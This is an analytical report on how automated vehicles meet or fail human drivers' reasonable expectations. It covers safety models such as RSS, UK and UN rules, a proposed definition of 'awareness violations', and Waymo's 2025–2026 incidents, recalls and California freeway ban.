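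De Cristofaro and colleagues found that a network trained to predict lane changes on German motorways did much worse in Hong Kong. Drivers in Hong Kong would presumably have similar trouble predicting the behavior of an automated car trained on German driving.

Driving customs are hard to turn into requirements. ISO 39003, an international standard on the ethics of automated driving, includes rules to show respect and kindness to other road users on every trip and to change lanes only into an empty slot. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues call such principles laudable but of little practical help. The lane-change rule, for example, is hard to apply when joining a slow queue, where there is no empty slot until another driver makes one. Courtesy to one person can also inconvenience others, as when a driver stops on a busy road to let someone out and ten cars behind have to brake.

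### What the car's movement conveys

Drivers also form expectations from what the vehicle is doing. In the merge, suppose the automated vehicle is letting the human driver in and needs to be ten metres behind after five seconds. It can brake gently from the start, at 0.8 metres per second squared, or hold its speed for three seconds and then brake at five metres per second squared. Both produce the same gap if the human driver keeps a steady speed. With gentle braking, the human driver sees the vehicle dropping back almost at once. With late braking, the driver sees no sign of yielding for the first three seconds, and the hard braking then alarms whoever is following.

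An automated vehicle can slow early to signal "go ahead" to other drivers, but this works only if it doesn't also slow for other reasons. If it slows whenever its software is uncertain, drivers will learn that slowing doesn't mean "go ahead".

Creeping forward is similarly ambiguous. At a four-way stop, drivers usually read it as an intention to go, but the vehicle may only be moving up to get a view past a parked van. Some planners create this ambiguity on purpose. The one by Peng and colleagues sometimes nudges the car forward before a planned stop. Drivers who noticed this would have good reason to stop treating a nudge as a sign that the car will go.

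Stopping short is a more convincing sign of yielding than flashing the headlights, because the vehicle would then take longer to reach the point where its path crosses the other driver's. At an acceleration of two metres per second squared, a car waiting two metres from that point can reach it in 1.4 seconds, while a car waiting eight metres back needs 2.8 seconds. The other driver therefore gains 1.4 seconds of safety if the vehicle moves off after all, whereas a headlight flash gives them no extra time. The drawback is that a car standing eight metres back may look broken down, or tempt someone else to pull into the space.

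### Lights and external displays

A display on the outside of the car could in principle show explicitly what the car is about to do, but there is little evidence on whether this helps other drivers. Scarì and colleagues note that research on how automated vehicles communicate deals mostly with pedestrians. Studies with drivers are scarcer, and most use simulated cars that follow a script and do not react to the participant.

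The pedestrian results may not apply to drivers, because drivers have less time to read a message. If two cars approach a narrow passage from opposite ends at 50 km/h each, the gap between them shrinks by about 28 metres a second, so a driver has 1.8 seconds to read and respond to a message that becomes readable at 50 metres. A driver alongside the vehicle on a slip road cannot see a display on its front. If two drivers see the words "go ahead", both may go at the same time.

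Regulators have discussed a simpler device, a marker lamp for automated vehicles. UN expert groups had not finished their work on it as of June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A lamp that showed when software was driving would help people choose which expectations to apply, but it would also show an impatient driver which car was most likely to give way.

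### Experience of automated cars

Drivers in San Francisco have had years to learn how Waymo's cars behave. Bindley writes that before Waymo changed the software, its cars would wait if they reached a stop sign at the same time as someone else, and they reliably let people in.

A driver's expectations of automated vehicles can lag behind a change in how the vehicles behave. Suppose a driver has met these vehicles 20 times at stop signs, and they gave way every time. A standard way to estimate the chance that the next one will give way is to add one imaginary case of each outcome, which gives 21 out of 22, or 95%. A software update then cuts the true rate to 50%. After ten more encounters, in which five vehicles give way, the estimate is still 26 out of 32, or 81%.

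Human driving habits in a city change gradually, so drivers' past experience of one another stays useful. But a developer can change how its whole fleet drives within days, and other drivers get no notice. Drivers may also apply what they learned from one company's cars to another's.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Several groups have proposed standards for how an automated vehicle should behave toward the people around it. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), written at the driving-technology company Mobileye, proposes the most mathematical one, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS turns five common-sense rules into formulas: a vehicle should not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly, or take right of way that others haven't given, and it should be careful where it can't see and avoid a crash if it can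 do so without causing another.

The first rule sets a minimum distance to the car in front:

*d* = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)² / (2*b*) − *w*² / (2*B*)

Here *v* is the speed of the car behind and *w* the speed of the car in front. The formula assumes a worst case in which the front car brakes as hard as it can, at *B*, while the rear car accelerates at *a* for the ρ seconds it takes to respond and then brakes at only *b*. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before braking, the third its braking distance, and the last the distance the front car covers while stopping. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

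Suppose both cars are doing 80 km/h, with a response time of half a second, *a* = 2, *b* = 4 and *B* = 8 metres a second squared. Then

*d* = 11.1 + 0.3 + 67.4 − 30.9 ≈ 48 metres

The driver in front can count on not being hit from behind when braking hard. The formula uses the current speed and the hardest plausible braking instead of a forecast, so it might have prevented Cruise's collision with the articulated bus if the software had applied it to the bus's rear section, which it could see.

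*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a proof, written in a theorem-proving program, that cars obeying the model do not collide in the direction of travel, provided the model's assumptions hold. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues note that models of this kind guarantee no crashes if every driver adopts them, which human drivers won't. The required following distance also depends heavily on the model's constants. It falls from 48 metres to 25 if the developer assumes that its car will brake at six metres per second squared instead of four. A 48-metre gap would leave room for others to cut in, while 25 metres is close to the ordinary spacing of motorway traffic.

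*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) raises a different criticism. RSS is meant to allow assertive driving but not aggressive driving, which is a social distinction. Its rules are written as equations of motion and not in a formal logic, so nobody can systematically work out what they require or permit. RSS also has little to do with courtesy, since a car could satisfy the distance rule without ever helping another driver merge.

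### IEEE 2846

The constants in a formula like this are assumptions about other people. IEEE 2846, a 2022 engineering standard, lists the kinds of assumption that a safety model must include about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users, such as how hard the car ahead might brake. It leaves the numbers to developers and regulators.

In the example above, if the developer assumes that the car in front can brake at no more than 6 metres per second squared instead of 8, the minimum distance drops from 48 metres to 38. So two companies could both follow the standard and keep noticeably different gaps.

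"Reasonably foreseeable" also falls between the two senses of expectation. A drunk driver running a red light is foreseeable, and Fraade-Blanar and colleagues use drunk driving as an example of what people do predict. But a car that allowed for a drunk driver at every green light would hardly move, so developers have to leave some real behaviour out of their assumptions. The standard covers what the vehicle may assume about people, but does not settle what people may assume about the vehicle.

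### The careful and competent driver

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The draft principles in the UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) set the minimum at that level. This is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted, or competent but not always careful.

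Under the ten draft principles, vehicles should follow traffic law and the Highway Code, behave in a way that other road users understand, and signal their intentions clearly. If a company compares its vehicles with human drivers, the data should come from drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and "follow traffic rules", so the company couldn't defend speeding by showing that local drivers speed.

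When an earlier government consulted on the standard, 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% against. Some wanted a more ambitious standard, while others doubted that vehicles could meet the proposed one or that it would reduce collisions. One respondent to a later call for evidence worried that a higher standard would make automated vehicles so cautious that human drivers would become more aggressive around them. Members of the public in government workshops found its wording somewhat ambiguous.

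The government proposes to test how automated vehicles behave. It has declined to set a numerical target, such as a percentage reduction in collisions, partly because early deployments will be too small to provide the data. The Dutch vehicle authority's benchmark for automated lane keeping is more concrete. The system is compared with a driver good enough to be admitted to training as a driving examiner.

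Computer models have not settled how a careful driver behaves. An earlier UN regulation on lane keeping includes two models of such a driver. According to Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman compared them with recorded human driving and found that one generally responded to hazards later than people did and the other earlier. The consultation on the draft principles closed on 9 September 2026.

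### The UN rules

In June 2026 a UN vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules come in two texts because some countries approve vehicles before sale, while others, including the United States, let manufacturers certify their own. The text for the first group is not yet in force. Under a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months.

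Much like the British standard, it requires an automated vehicle to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. It also forbids unreasonable disruption of traffic, the requirement most relevant to other drivers. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises the guidance Britain proposed on that clause in April 2026. Under the proposal, a vehicle joining a motorway from a slip road, or waiting to turn across oncoming traffic, may oblige others to adjust their speed without breaching the rule. On this reading, human drivers should expect to make the same small adjustments for an automated vehicle that they make for each other.

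What counts as unreasonable is left to judgement. The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft of the second text contains no quantitative performance requirements. Manufacturers instead present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. This allows for different kinds of technology, but a driver could not learn from it how much space an automated car will leave. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), China's delegate said her country's own regulation would add more detailed provisions. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international motoring federation, called the rules a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology.

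### Waymo's account of good driving

Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, four of whom work at Waymo, propose a broader idea they call Drivership, in which a good driver does what drivers ought to do, within the limits of what is feasible. Nobody can reasonably expect a car to stop from 97 km/h in 23 metres, because the shortest stopping distance they cite from that speed is 26 metres.

Drivers may have expectations about what others will do, what they ought to do, and what they could do to improve the road system. After a minor collision on a freeway, for example, people may predict that the other driver will flee and think that both drivers ought to pull onto the shoulder. It would be safer still if both left at the next exit, and this could become the norm if enough people came to expect it.

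In this account, safety takes priority over courtesy, so a discourteous manoeuvre can count as good driving if it is safe, but a dangerous one never can. The researchers suggest measuring the vehicle's behaviour against reference models. One represents how quickly a sober driver watching the road would respond to a hazard. Another estimates how much the vehicle's braking or lane changes would surprise the people around it. The researchers argue that conflicts usually begin with a surprise.

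The weak point is deciding which norms count. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues accept that there is no single source for them, and suggest using regulations, driver training materials, interviews and even casual conversations. They offer no thresholds and leave variation between places for later discussion. A company applying the idea to its own cars would have a lot of freedom to choose which expectations the cars had to meet.

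### Should an automated vehicle drive like the locals?

What other drivers may expect has become a practical question because Waymo's cars in San Francisco had become noticeably bolder by late 2025. Bindley reports that two of them changed lanes in a zigzag through a tunnel, and that another, at a four-way stop, set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes without signalling. Ludwick told her that Waymo had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand in such a busy city because overly passive cars disrupt traffic. *Are Waymos Driving More Like Humans?*, a January 2026 podcast episode from The Journal, also covered the change.

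There is a good case for automated vehicles driving like the cars around them. This makes them easier to predict, and a car that always waits encourages other drivers to push in and can block the road. One regular passenger told Bindley that she avoided taking Waymo downtown after a car got stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked vehicle, but that she now uses it there without trouble.

But some local habits are dangerous. If two cars brake at 7 m/s², one from 50 km/h and the other from 60 km/h, the slower car stops in 13.8 metres, while the faster one is still doing 33 km/h after the same distance. An automated vehicle that matched the traffic on the town road would please the driver behind it but increase the danger to a child who ran out in front.

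Strict compliance has other advantages. The law is the same for residents and visitors, whereas local customs are known mainly to locals. A human who rolls through a stop sign makes a decision about one junction, but a fleet repeats its software's decision wherever the same conditions arise. People may also doubt that software can tell when breaking a rule is harmless. Cossette Drossler, a San Francisco resident, told Bindley that she makes rolling stops when it is safe but doesn't entirely trust Waymo's cars to judge the risk. Waymo says it designs its cars to stop fully. In *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), experts described following traffic rules as a moral baseline but also wanted courteous driving that doesn't threaten others.

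When police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn in September 2025, they could not issue a ticket because there was no driver. A state law due to take effect in July 2026 would make operators liable for such violations, according to EVMagz's *Waymo Robotaxis Shift to More Assertive Driving Style, Confirmed by Alphabet Unit*.

Waymo's safety record can't show whether the change from cautious to assertive driving made its cars safer or more dangerous, because the totals combine both kinds of driving. The company told Bindley that its cars had 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers, and it has since published an analysis covering 270 million miles to the end of June 2026.

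Only some of the driving that people call assertive is defensible. Going around the delivery truck is defensible because the rules conflict. The law mostly lets drivers decide how promptly to take their turn at a four-way stop or when to claim a fair gap in a merge, so the vehicle has good reason to follow local custom there. The U-turn in San Bruno broke a clear rule, and Bindley's account mentions no competing rule that would excuse it. Custom does not justify speeding, because the people most at risk never agreed to it.

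A vehicle that keeps to 50 when others do 60 will still surprise people. It can reduce the surprise by keeping a steady speed and avoiding sudden braking, so that drivers behind have time to notice. Some will overtake anyway, a few of them badly, and a developer that chooses strict compliance has to count those overtakes among the drawbacks of that choice.

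## What counts as an awareness violation

An awareness violation has to be a failure that another driver could fairly complain about, so an automated vehicle can surprise a driver without committing one. Researchers have defined the term twice, 22 years apart and for very different machines.

### The 2003 definition

Drury and colleagues defined an awareness violation as a failure to provide awareness information that someone should have. They drew on the 2002 rescue competition, in which teams sent robots through a mock disaster site to look for simulated victims. The operators could not see the site directly and had to work out what was happening from what the robots sent back.

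The researchers looked for critical incidents, such as a robot damaging the site, and traced them to awareness violations, mostly on the operator's side. For example, an operator could turn the camera aside to look at a victim, forget to turn it back, and then drive the robot one way while looking another.

An analyst can apply this definition as a checklist. The five kinds of awareness set out what each person and robot should know, and the analyst checks whether they had that information when they needed it. A violation doesn't depend on what the operator expected or on whether harm followed. If an operator loses track of the robot's position, that is a violation even if the robot is moving down an empty corridor.

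### The 2025 definition

Scarì and colleagues define awareness violations in driving as situations in which the automated vehicle "fails to provide expected awareness or responses, leading to misinterpretations by human drivers". The definition appears in their list of the components of human awareness, and they give no example of a violation.

The 2003 definition concerns missing information, while the 2025 one also covers a missing response. In the merge, the automated vehicle's software might track the car on the slip road perfectly, estimate a 0.92 probability that its driver means to go first, and still keep the vehicle at the same speed and close the gap. The software is missing no information, but the driver does not get the response they were counting on.

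The two definitions also come from different problems. In 2002 a person had too little information about a robot, and the obvious remedy was a better display. On the road, the software has too little information about a person, so developers have to improve its sensing, driver model or planner. The 2003 definition allowed for this second problem, although the competition produced no example of it.

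The newer definition keeps the word "provide" from the older one, which makes it ambiguous. "Expected awareness" could mean that the vehicle should have noticed the driver, or that it should have let the driver know it had noticed. Suppose the vehicle detects the car on the slip road and plans to let it in, but holds its speed for three seconds before braking. Those three seconds are a violation only on the second reading. The first reading fits the framework better, because detecting, modelling and adapting are things the vehicle does, and Scarì and colleagues put legibility in a separate domain.

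### Five candidate conditions

Scarì and colleagues offer no test for deciding particular cases. The breakdown below, with its test cases and verdicts, is an original analysis and not part of their framework. Their sentence, and its place in the list, suggest five conditions:

1. A human driver is involved.
2. That driver's expectation is reasonable.
3. The vehicle does not meet the expectation.
4. The cause lies in how the software detected, modelled or adapted to the driver.
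5. The driver misreads the vehicle as a result.

### Which driver, and what they may count on

An awareness violation must involve a human driver, but only because the framework covers encounters with human-driven vehicles. An automated vehicle that enters a closed lane when nobody is there has done something dangerous and probably unlawful, but it has not failed to take account of a driver. The same is true of two automated vehicles that block each other. A car that frightens a cyclist also shows poor human awareness in the wider robotics sense, and a sensible developer would record that too.

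It matters which driver is meant, because a manoeuvre can suit one driver and fail another. Suppose an automated vehicle on a main road detects a car waiting in a side street, correctly predicts that its driver wants to pull out, and unexpectedly stops to let them. A driver following 20 metres behind at 50 km/h, who takes 1.5 seconds to react, covers 21 metres before braking, so they will hit the automated vehicle unless they brake harder than it did. The driver in the side street, who expected the vehicle to go past, has to guess whether it is letting them out or has broken down.

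This is an awareness violation towards the driver behind, and arguably towards the waiting driver as well, because the vehicle adapted too much to one person and not at all to another. Verdicts on real cases should therefore name the driver concerned, since a vehicle may be aware of one driver but not another.

The 2025 definition uses the word "expected" without limiting whose expectations count. If every expectation counted, an automated vehicle that stopped fully at a stop sign would commit a violation against a following driver who expected it to roll through. A developer could then reduce its awareness violations by programming its fleet to break the law. So the expectation must be one a driver may reasonably hold, judged by traffic law, custom and the other standards that apply to automated vehicles.

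An automated vehicle can fail the driver behind it by braking too hard, even when it is right to stop. That driver cannot reasonably count on the vehicle running a stop sign, but can count on it not braking as hard as it would for a child running into the road. From 30 km/h, a car braking at 2 m/s² stops in about 17 metres and four seconds, while one braking at 6 m/s² stops in less than six metres and 1.4 seconds. An analyst who records the expectation only as "stops at the sign" would miss this failure.

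Suppose a driver runs into the back of an automated vehicle standing at a red light. The driver could reasonably have expected the vehicle to stop there, so there is no awareness violation, however bad the damage, unless the vehicle stopped so late and so sharply that an attentive driver could not have reacted in time. If the vehicle had stopped at a green light because its software mistook a reflection for a red light, the damage might be the same, but the driver behind would have a legitimate complaint.

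The third condition, that the vehicle did not do what the driver could count on, needs a time limit, because a response that comes after the driver has had to decide is not much better than none. The driver on the slip road has nine seconds. If changing lane takes about four of them, they have to know by the fifth second whether the automated vehicle will make room. If it starts to slow in the seventh, the driver has probably given up and braked to join behind, and the two cars are level again.

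### Does the cause matter?

Motor1's *The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won't Move* describes a woman waiting behind two Waymo robotaxis that stayed still through ten green lights. She posted the video on TikTok on 20 May 2026, after about 50 minutes in the queue and a call to 911. She advertises "skits" among other things on her channel, so the video may be staged. If it is real, the Waymos did not behave as the drivers behind them could reasonably expect.

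The video cannot show why the cars stood still. A fault may have disabled them, as a dead battery would disable a human-driven car, or they may have been waiting for remote staff to approve the next move. In either case, the blockage had little to do with their awareness of the drivers behind. But if the software was working and the planner gave no weight to the queue, that was an awareness failure.

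The people in the queue lose the same 50 minutes and come away with the same opinion of robotaxis whatever the cause, so a researcher who studies trust might want to count both kinds of case. But if every breakdown is an awareness violation, the number of violations no longer indicates how well the software detects, models and adapts to drivers, which is what the component is supposed to cover. The cause condition should therefore stay. With this condition, an outsider with a video can often identify only a suspected violation and needs the vehicle's records to confirm it.

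Manufacturers' filings sometimes narrow down the cause. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns Waymo vehicles that stopped, or were stopping, for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, then moved off before the lights had gone off or the arm had gone back in. The software must have detected the bus, since the vehicles responded to it, so the fault came after detection, in how long they kept up the response. The children are the ones in danger, but the fault also affects a human driver, because the bus driver opens the doors expecting traffic to stay stopped.

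According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether Waymo's software update had failed to stop its cars from passing school buses. Most of the incidents happened after the company said it had deployed the update.

### Does anyone have to misread the vehicle?

Suppose an automated vehicle's software fails to detect a car two lanes away, but the vehicle stays in its own lane and the other driver never knows. This is a violation under the 2003 definition, because the vehicle lacks information it should have, but not under the 2025 definition, because the vehicle did everything the other driver was counting on.

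That is defensible if the aim is to count failures between a vehicle and a driver, but the count is a poor guide to how well the vehicle detects people. Suppose the software misses one car in 100, and the automated vehicle is about to move into the missed car's path one time in 50. Then only one encounter in 5,000 produces a violation, and a vehicle with this serious flaw has an 82% chance of getting through 1,000 encounters without one.

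The missed car is not a violation because it did not break anyone's expectations, so we can't use it to tell whether a violation requires misreading. A better test is a vehicle that fails people in a way they have learned to predict.

Defining an awareness violation as one in which a human driver misreads the vehicle is a mistake, because it rewards the developer when drivers adapt to the vehicle. Suppose a fleet regularly cuts in half a second ahead of other cars. In the first month, nine out of ten drivers are surprised and brake late. After a year, local drivers know these vehicles and slow down as soon as they see one, so only one in ten is still surprised. Under this definition, violations have fallen by almost 90%, although the software is the same.

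Misreading is probably better treated as the usual result of an awareness violation, and one that makes it more dangerous, than as a requirement. Without that requirement, a car that pushes in openly and predictably commits a violation even though it confuses nobody. Scarì and colleagues have a separate dimension, sociability, under which such a car could be classified instead. But the car's planner has failed to adjust to the other driver, and adjusting to drivers is a component of human awareness. A researcher who follows the 2025 wording strictly will count fewer violations, and should explain which version they used.

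### Crashes, offences, prediction errors and poor legibility

Awareness violations often occur together with other failures, but each can occur alone.

| | Example with no awareness violation | Awareness violation without it |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | A driver hits an automated vehicle that is waiting at a red light | The vehicle cuts in front of a driver, who brakes in time |
| Traffic offence | The vehicle makes an illegal U-turn on an empty street | The vehicle never makes room for merging drivers, in a place where custom but not law calls for it |
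| Prediction error | The software places a car five metres too far forward, but the planner has left plenty of room | The software correctly predicts that a driver will go first, and the planner moves anyway |
| Poor legibility | The vehicle slows gently for a hazard that the drivers behind cannot see | The vehicle makes it obvious that it will push in, and pushes in |

Cruise's collision with the articulated bus was a crash, a prediction error and an awareness violation at once. The bus driver had pulled out and slowed, and could count on the car behind to brake for the part of the bus in front of it. The car braked late because its forecast was wrong, and the late braking was the violation. With the same wrong forecast but a gap 40 metres longer, the car would have had time to correct itself, and the only failure would have been the prediction error.

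Every forecast of a driver's path has some error, so a prediction error is not a violation in itself. It becomes one when it leads the vehicle to withhold a response. The last column of the table covers the case where the prediction is right but the planner gives the wrong weight to the other driver's interests. Checking only the accuracy of the driver model would not reveal this fault.

An awareness violation requires someone who was relying on the vehicle to behave a certain way, whereas a car can commit most traffic offences with nobody around. The two still overlap heavily, because drivers often rely on other people to follow the rules.

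Poor legibility is the hardest of the four to separate from an awareness violation, because both leave drivers confused. A vehicle is legible if people can infer its next move, while a violation depends on whether they could count on that move. The vehicle that makes room on the motorway by braking late and hard is difficult to read for three seconds, and then does the right thing. A driver's report of confusion is evidence that something went wrong, but doesn't show which of the two problems occurred. To find out, a researcher would need to know what the driver was counting on and whether the software had registered the driver at the time.

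### The Waymo at the traffic break

On Friday 6 November 2026, California Highway Patrol (CHP) officers were holding back northbound traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco to clear debris from the road. This routine manoeuvre is called a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that one or more patrol cars usually join the freeway, switch on their lights and zigzag slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. This leaves an empty stretch of road ahead of them where crews can work.

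A driverless Waymo reached traffic being held near John Daly Boulevard. *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* (Potter) reports that it edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and then paused. One patrol car swerved into the gap. The CHP told a local television station that several officers had used their cars to block the Waymo, which eventually returned to its lane behind them. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) adds that it drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police cut it off. Nobody was hurt.

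Someone in the first row of traffic filmed the encounter, and the video was viewed more than 3.3 million times. The CHP had no contact with Waymo about it before or afterwards, so the officers improvised the block without help from the company's remote staff. Potter found no report of a citation.

Much of this case is clear under the conditions above. The officers were driving, so human drivers were involved, and the Waymo did not stay behind them as they expected. That expectation was reasonable, and not only because they were police. Hogan writes that he had never heard of a traffic break when he first encountered one in California. He was confused, but he slowed down and stayed back when he saw police cars swerving in front of him with their lights on. If a newcomer can work out what to do without knowing the rule, it is reasonable to expect the same of an automated vehicle that drives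 these freeways every day.

The cause is less certain, and at least three explanations fit the video, including the pause before the gap. The software may have failed to recognise the vehicles as police cars with their lights on, which would be a detection failure. It may have recognised them but predicted their motion as if they were just slow vehicles, without inferring that they meant to hold everyone back. Or it may have inferred this and still given too much weight to making progress. All three count as awareness failures, but each would need a different fix.

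A fourth possible explanation is that Waymo's software mistook the queue for an obstruction, which would make the incident less a failure of driver awareness. Waymo has programmed its cars to go around obstructions such as double-parked trucks, and a stopped queue with space beside it looks rather like one. Potter describes a stopped line of cars, but Rivers and Hogan describe a rolling roadblock. If the patrol cars were still weaving across the lanes, this explanation is less plausible.

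The traffic break is also a rare case on the road that fits the 2003 definition about as well as the 2025 one. Unlike ordinary drivers, the officers were giving a command through the way they drove. The vehicle apparently lacked information it should have had, that the officers were telling it to stay back, and it also did not respond as expected.

It is harder to say who misread the Waymo. The officers worked out what it was doing in time to close the gap. They may have assumed at first that it would stay in line like everyone else, but a video can't show that. It would be strange if a violation depended on what an officer was thinking a few seconds earlier, which is another reason not to require misreading.

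The people most at risk from a misreading were farther up the road. Hogan worries that one patrol car may have to control as many as six lanes, and that a robotaxi could slip past it onto a stretch that workers or police think is effectively closed, where they would have no reason to look out for it.

### The freeway restriction

On 11 November, five days after the traffic break, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) changed Waymo's permit to bar its driverless cars from the state's freeways. The DMV made the change public on 17 November. In an email quoted by Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, the DMV cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" and described two recent incidents, the traffic break and one the day before it, when three Waymos entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame.

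News outlets disagreed about which incident prompted the ban. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*, attributed the ban to the traffic break, while CBS News' headline, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, pointed to the construction zones. The DMV's explanation supports CBS, since its spokesperson, quoted by Rivers, attributed the hazard to "recurring incursions" into active construction zones and did not mention police. The traffic break probably still had some influence, because the DMV named it in the email and made the response to emergency vehicles one of its conditions for lifting the ban.

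By November, vehicles entering construction zones had been a known problem for seven months. Quartz (2026) lists one incident in Phoenix on 11 April, five more there on 19 April, and one in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, when seven vehicles drove past traffic cones into lanes where crews were working. Waymo paused its freeway rides in May, recalled its software in June, and resumed the rides later in the year.

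Waymo wrote in the June recall report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), that a vehicle could enter a freeway construction zone and drive through it at speed. It said this could happen because the software failed to recognise the zone, because it was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or for both reasons.

Failing to recognise a construction zone is a different failure from the one at the traffic break, because a planner needs no driver model to stay out of a closed lane. There may well be a human driver in the zone, such as someone reversing a lorry, who reasonably relies on the closure, and the Waymo fails to meet that expectation. But the Waymo would have gone in whether or not the lorry was there, so the cause is not a failure to detect, model or adapt to its driver. The failure is no less serious, since a car at freeway speed among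 people on foot is more dangerous than most awareness violations.

Waymo's other reason comes closer. The filing does not list the "other freeway hazards", but if they included cars, a vehicle might have swerved through the cones to avoid a human driver who was drifting or braking, adapting to that driver but putting the workers at risk.

Waymo told Paoletto that it was working with the DMV and other state officials to resume freeway driving, and pointed out that the Highway 101 incident had caused no collisions or injuries. It also went further than the DMV had ordered. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin as well as in the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles County. It kept testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel, and called the episodes "largely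 isolated incidents".

That description is hard to reconcile with the number of incidents. According to Rivers, Waymo's next recall filing listed eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Before the cars return, the DMV wants evidence that they can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. It has given no timetable.

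### The November recalls

Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA on 19 November. Each appears to cover its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles, and both remedies are software changes that don't require a workshop visit.

The closed-lane recall covers cars that enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. Waymo had no permanent fix when it filed the recall, and is keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime. Rivers connects this recall with the traffic break, but it is unclear whether the 6 November incident is one of the eight that Waymo counted. If it is, Waymo has put it in the same category as driving past cones. That may be reasonable for a recall, which classifies incidents by what the car did, but it doesn't distinguish misjudging a lane from misjudging the people who were closing it.

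The other recall concerns intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. Waymo says the recall followed a collision in which one of its cars obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers summarises the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo finished installing the corrected software on 6 November, the day of the traffic break, so the fix can't have been a response to that incident.

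The software most likely dropped the officer's instruction to stop when a van drove past and blocked its view of the officer. The instruction still applied, and a person who had seen the raised hand would normally wait until the officer came back into view. Cruise's software made roughly the opposite mistake with the articulated bus, when it relied too much on something it could no longer see.

The human drivers here are the people on the crossing road, not the officer on foot. Once the officer has waved them through, they can reasonably expect the held traffic to stay stopped. If a held Waymo moves off anyway, it commits an awareness violation towards them, even if its software has detected all their cars.

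## How awareness violations are found and measured

To identify an awareness violation, a researcher has to know what the human driver could count on, what the automated vehicle did, and what its software had detected and predicted. Video shows what the vehicle did, questionnaires help establish what the driver expected, and only the vehicle's logs show what the software had detected and predicted. No current method covers all three, so each misses some violations.

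### Reviewing incidents afterwards

The simplest measure is a count of the violations that occur during a robot's task. Steinfeld and colleagues, who took the idea from Drury's group, thought it particularly well suited to critical incident analysis, in which investigators reconstruct a problem afterwards. For the Waymo at the traffic break, investigators would establish what the officers could count on the vehicle to do, find when it did otherwise, and check the logs to see whether the software had recognised the patrol cars as police.

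A review of a known incident can establish the cause if reviewers have the logs, but it misses violations that other drivers compensate for. If a fleet cuts in on 1,000 drivers in a year and 990 of them brake in time and tell nobody, reviewers will hear of ten cases. The number of reported cases would also fall as local drivers learned to leave these vehicles more room.

*A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams* (Senaratne, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reviews a way to find smaller failures among robot operators. One observer notes what goes wrong in the field, another notes what the operator does in the control room, and comparing their notes shows what the operator didn't know. The results depend heavily on the observers' expertise. The review also describes a finer measure, the delay between a robot needing help and its operator realising this.

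That measure could be reversed for driving, to give the delay between when a human driver needs a response and when the vehicle starts to respond. In the earlier merge, the driver needed to know by the fifth second and the vehicle began to slow in the seventh, so the response was two seconds late. A delay gives more information than a yes or no, but somebody still has to decide when the driver needed the response.

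### Filming real encounters

Researchers can also look for problems in ordinary traffic, without waiting for a crash. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023), *The Halting Problem* (2023) by Brown, Broth and Vinkhuyzen studied 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos that enthusiasts had filmed while trying out self-driving cars. The main problem they found was that the cars were bad at judging when to give way and when someone was giving way to them.

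In one clip, a car slows near a family of four standing at the kerb of a residential street. The two adults wave it on, but it stops next to them for 11 seconds, then moves off just as they start to cross. Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Self-driving vehicles fall short on understanding social interactions* describes a clip in which a car with the right of way let five other drivers go first.

The method draws heavily on conversation analysis, in which researchers go through a recorded conversation turn by turn and treat each reply as evidence of how the speaker understood the previous remark. On the road, movements take the place of replies. Brown (2024), in *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads*, writes that road users combine movements to make and accept offers, show urgency and make requests. The wave in the clip shows that the adults thought the slowing car was offering to let them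 go first, and that they declined.

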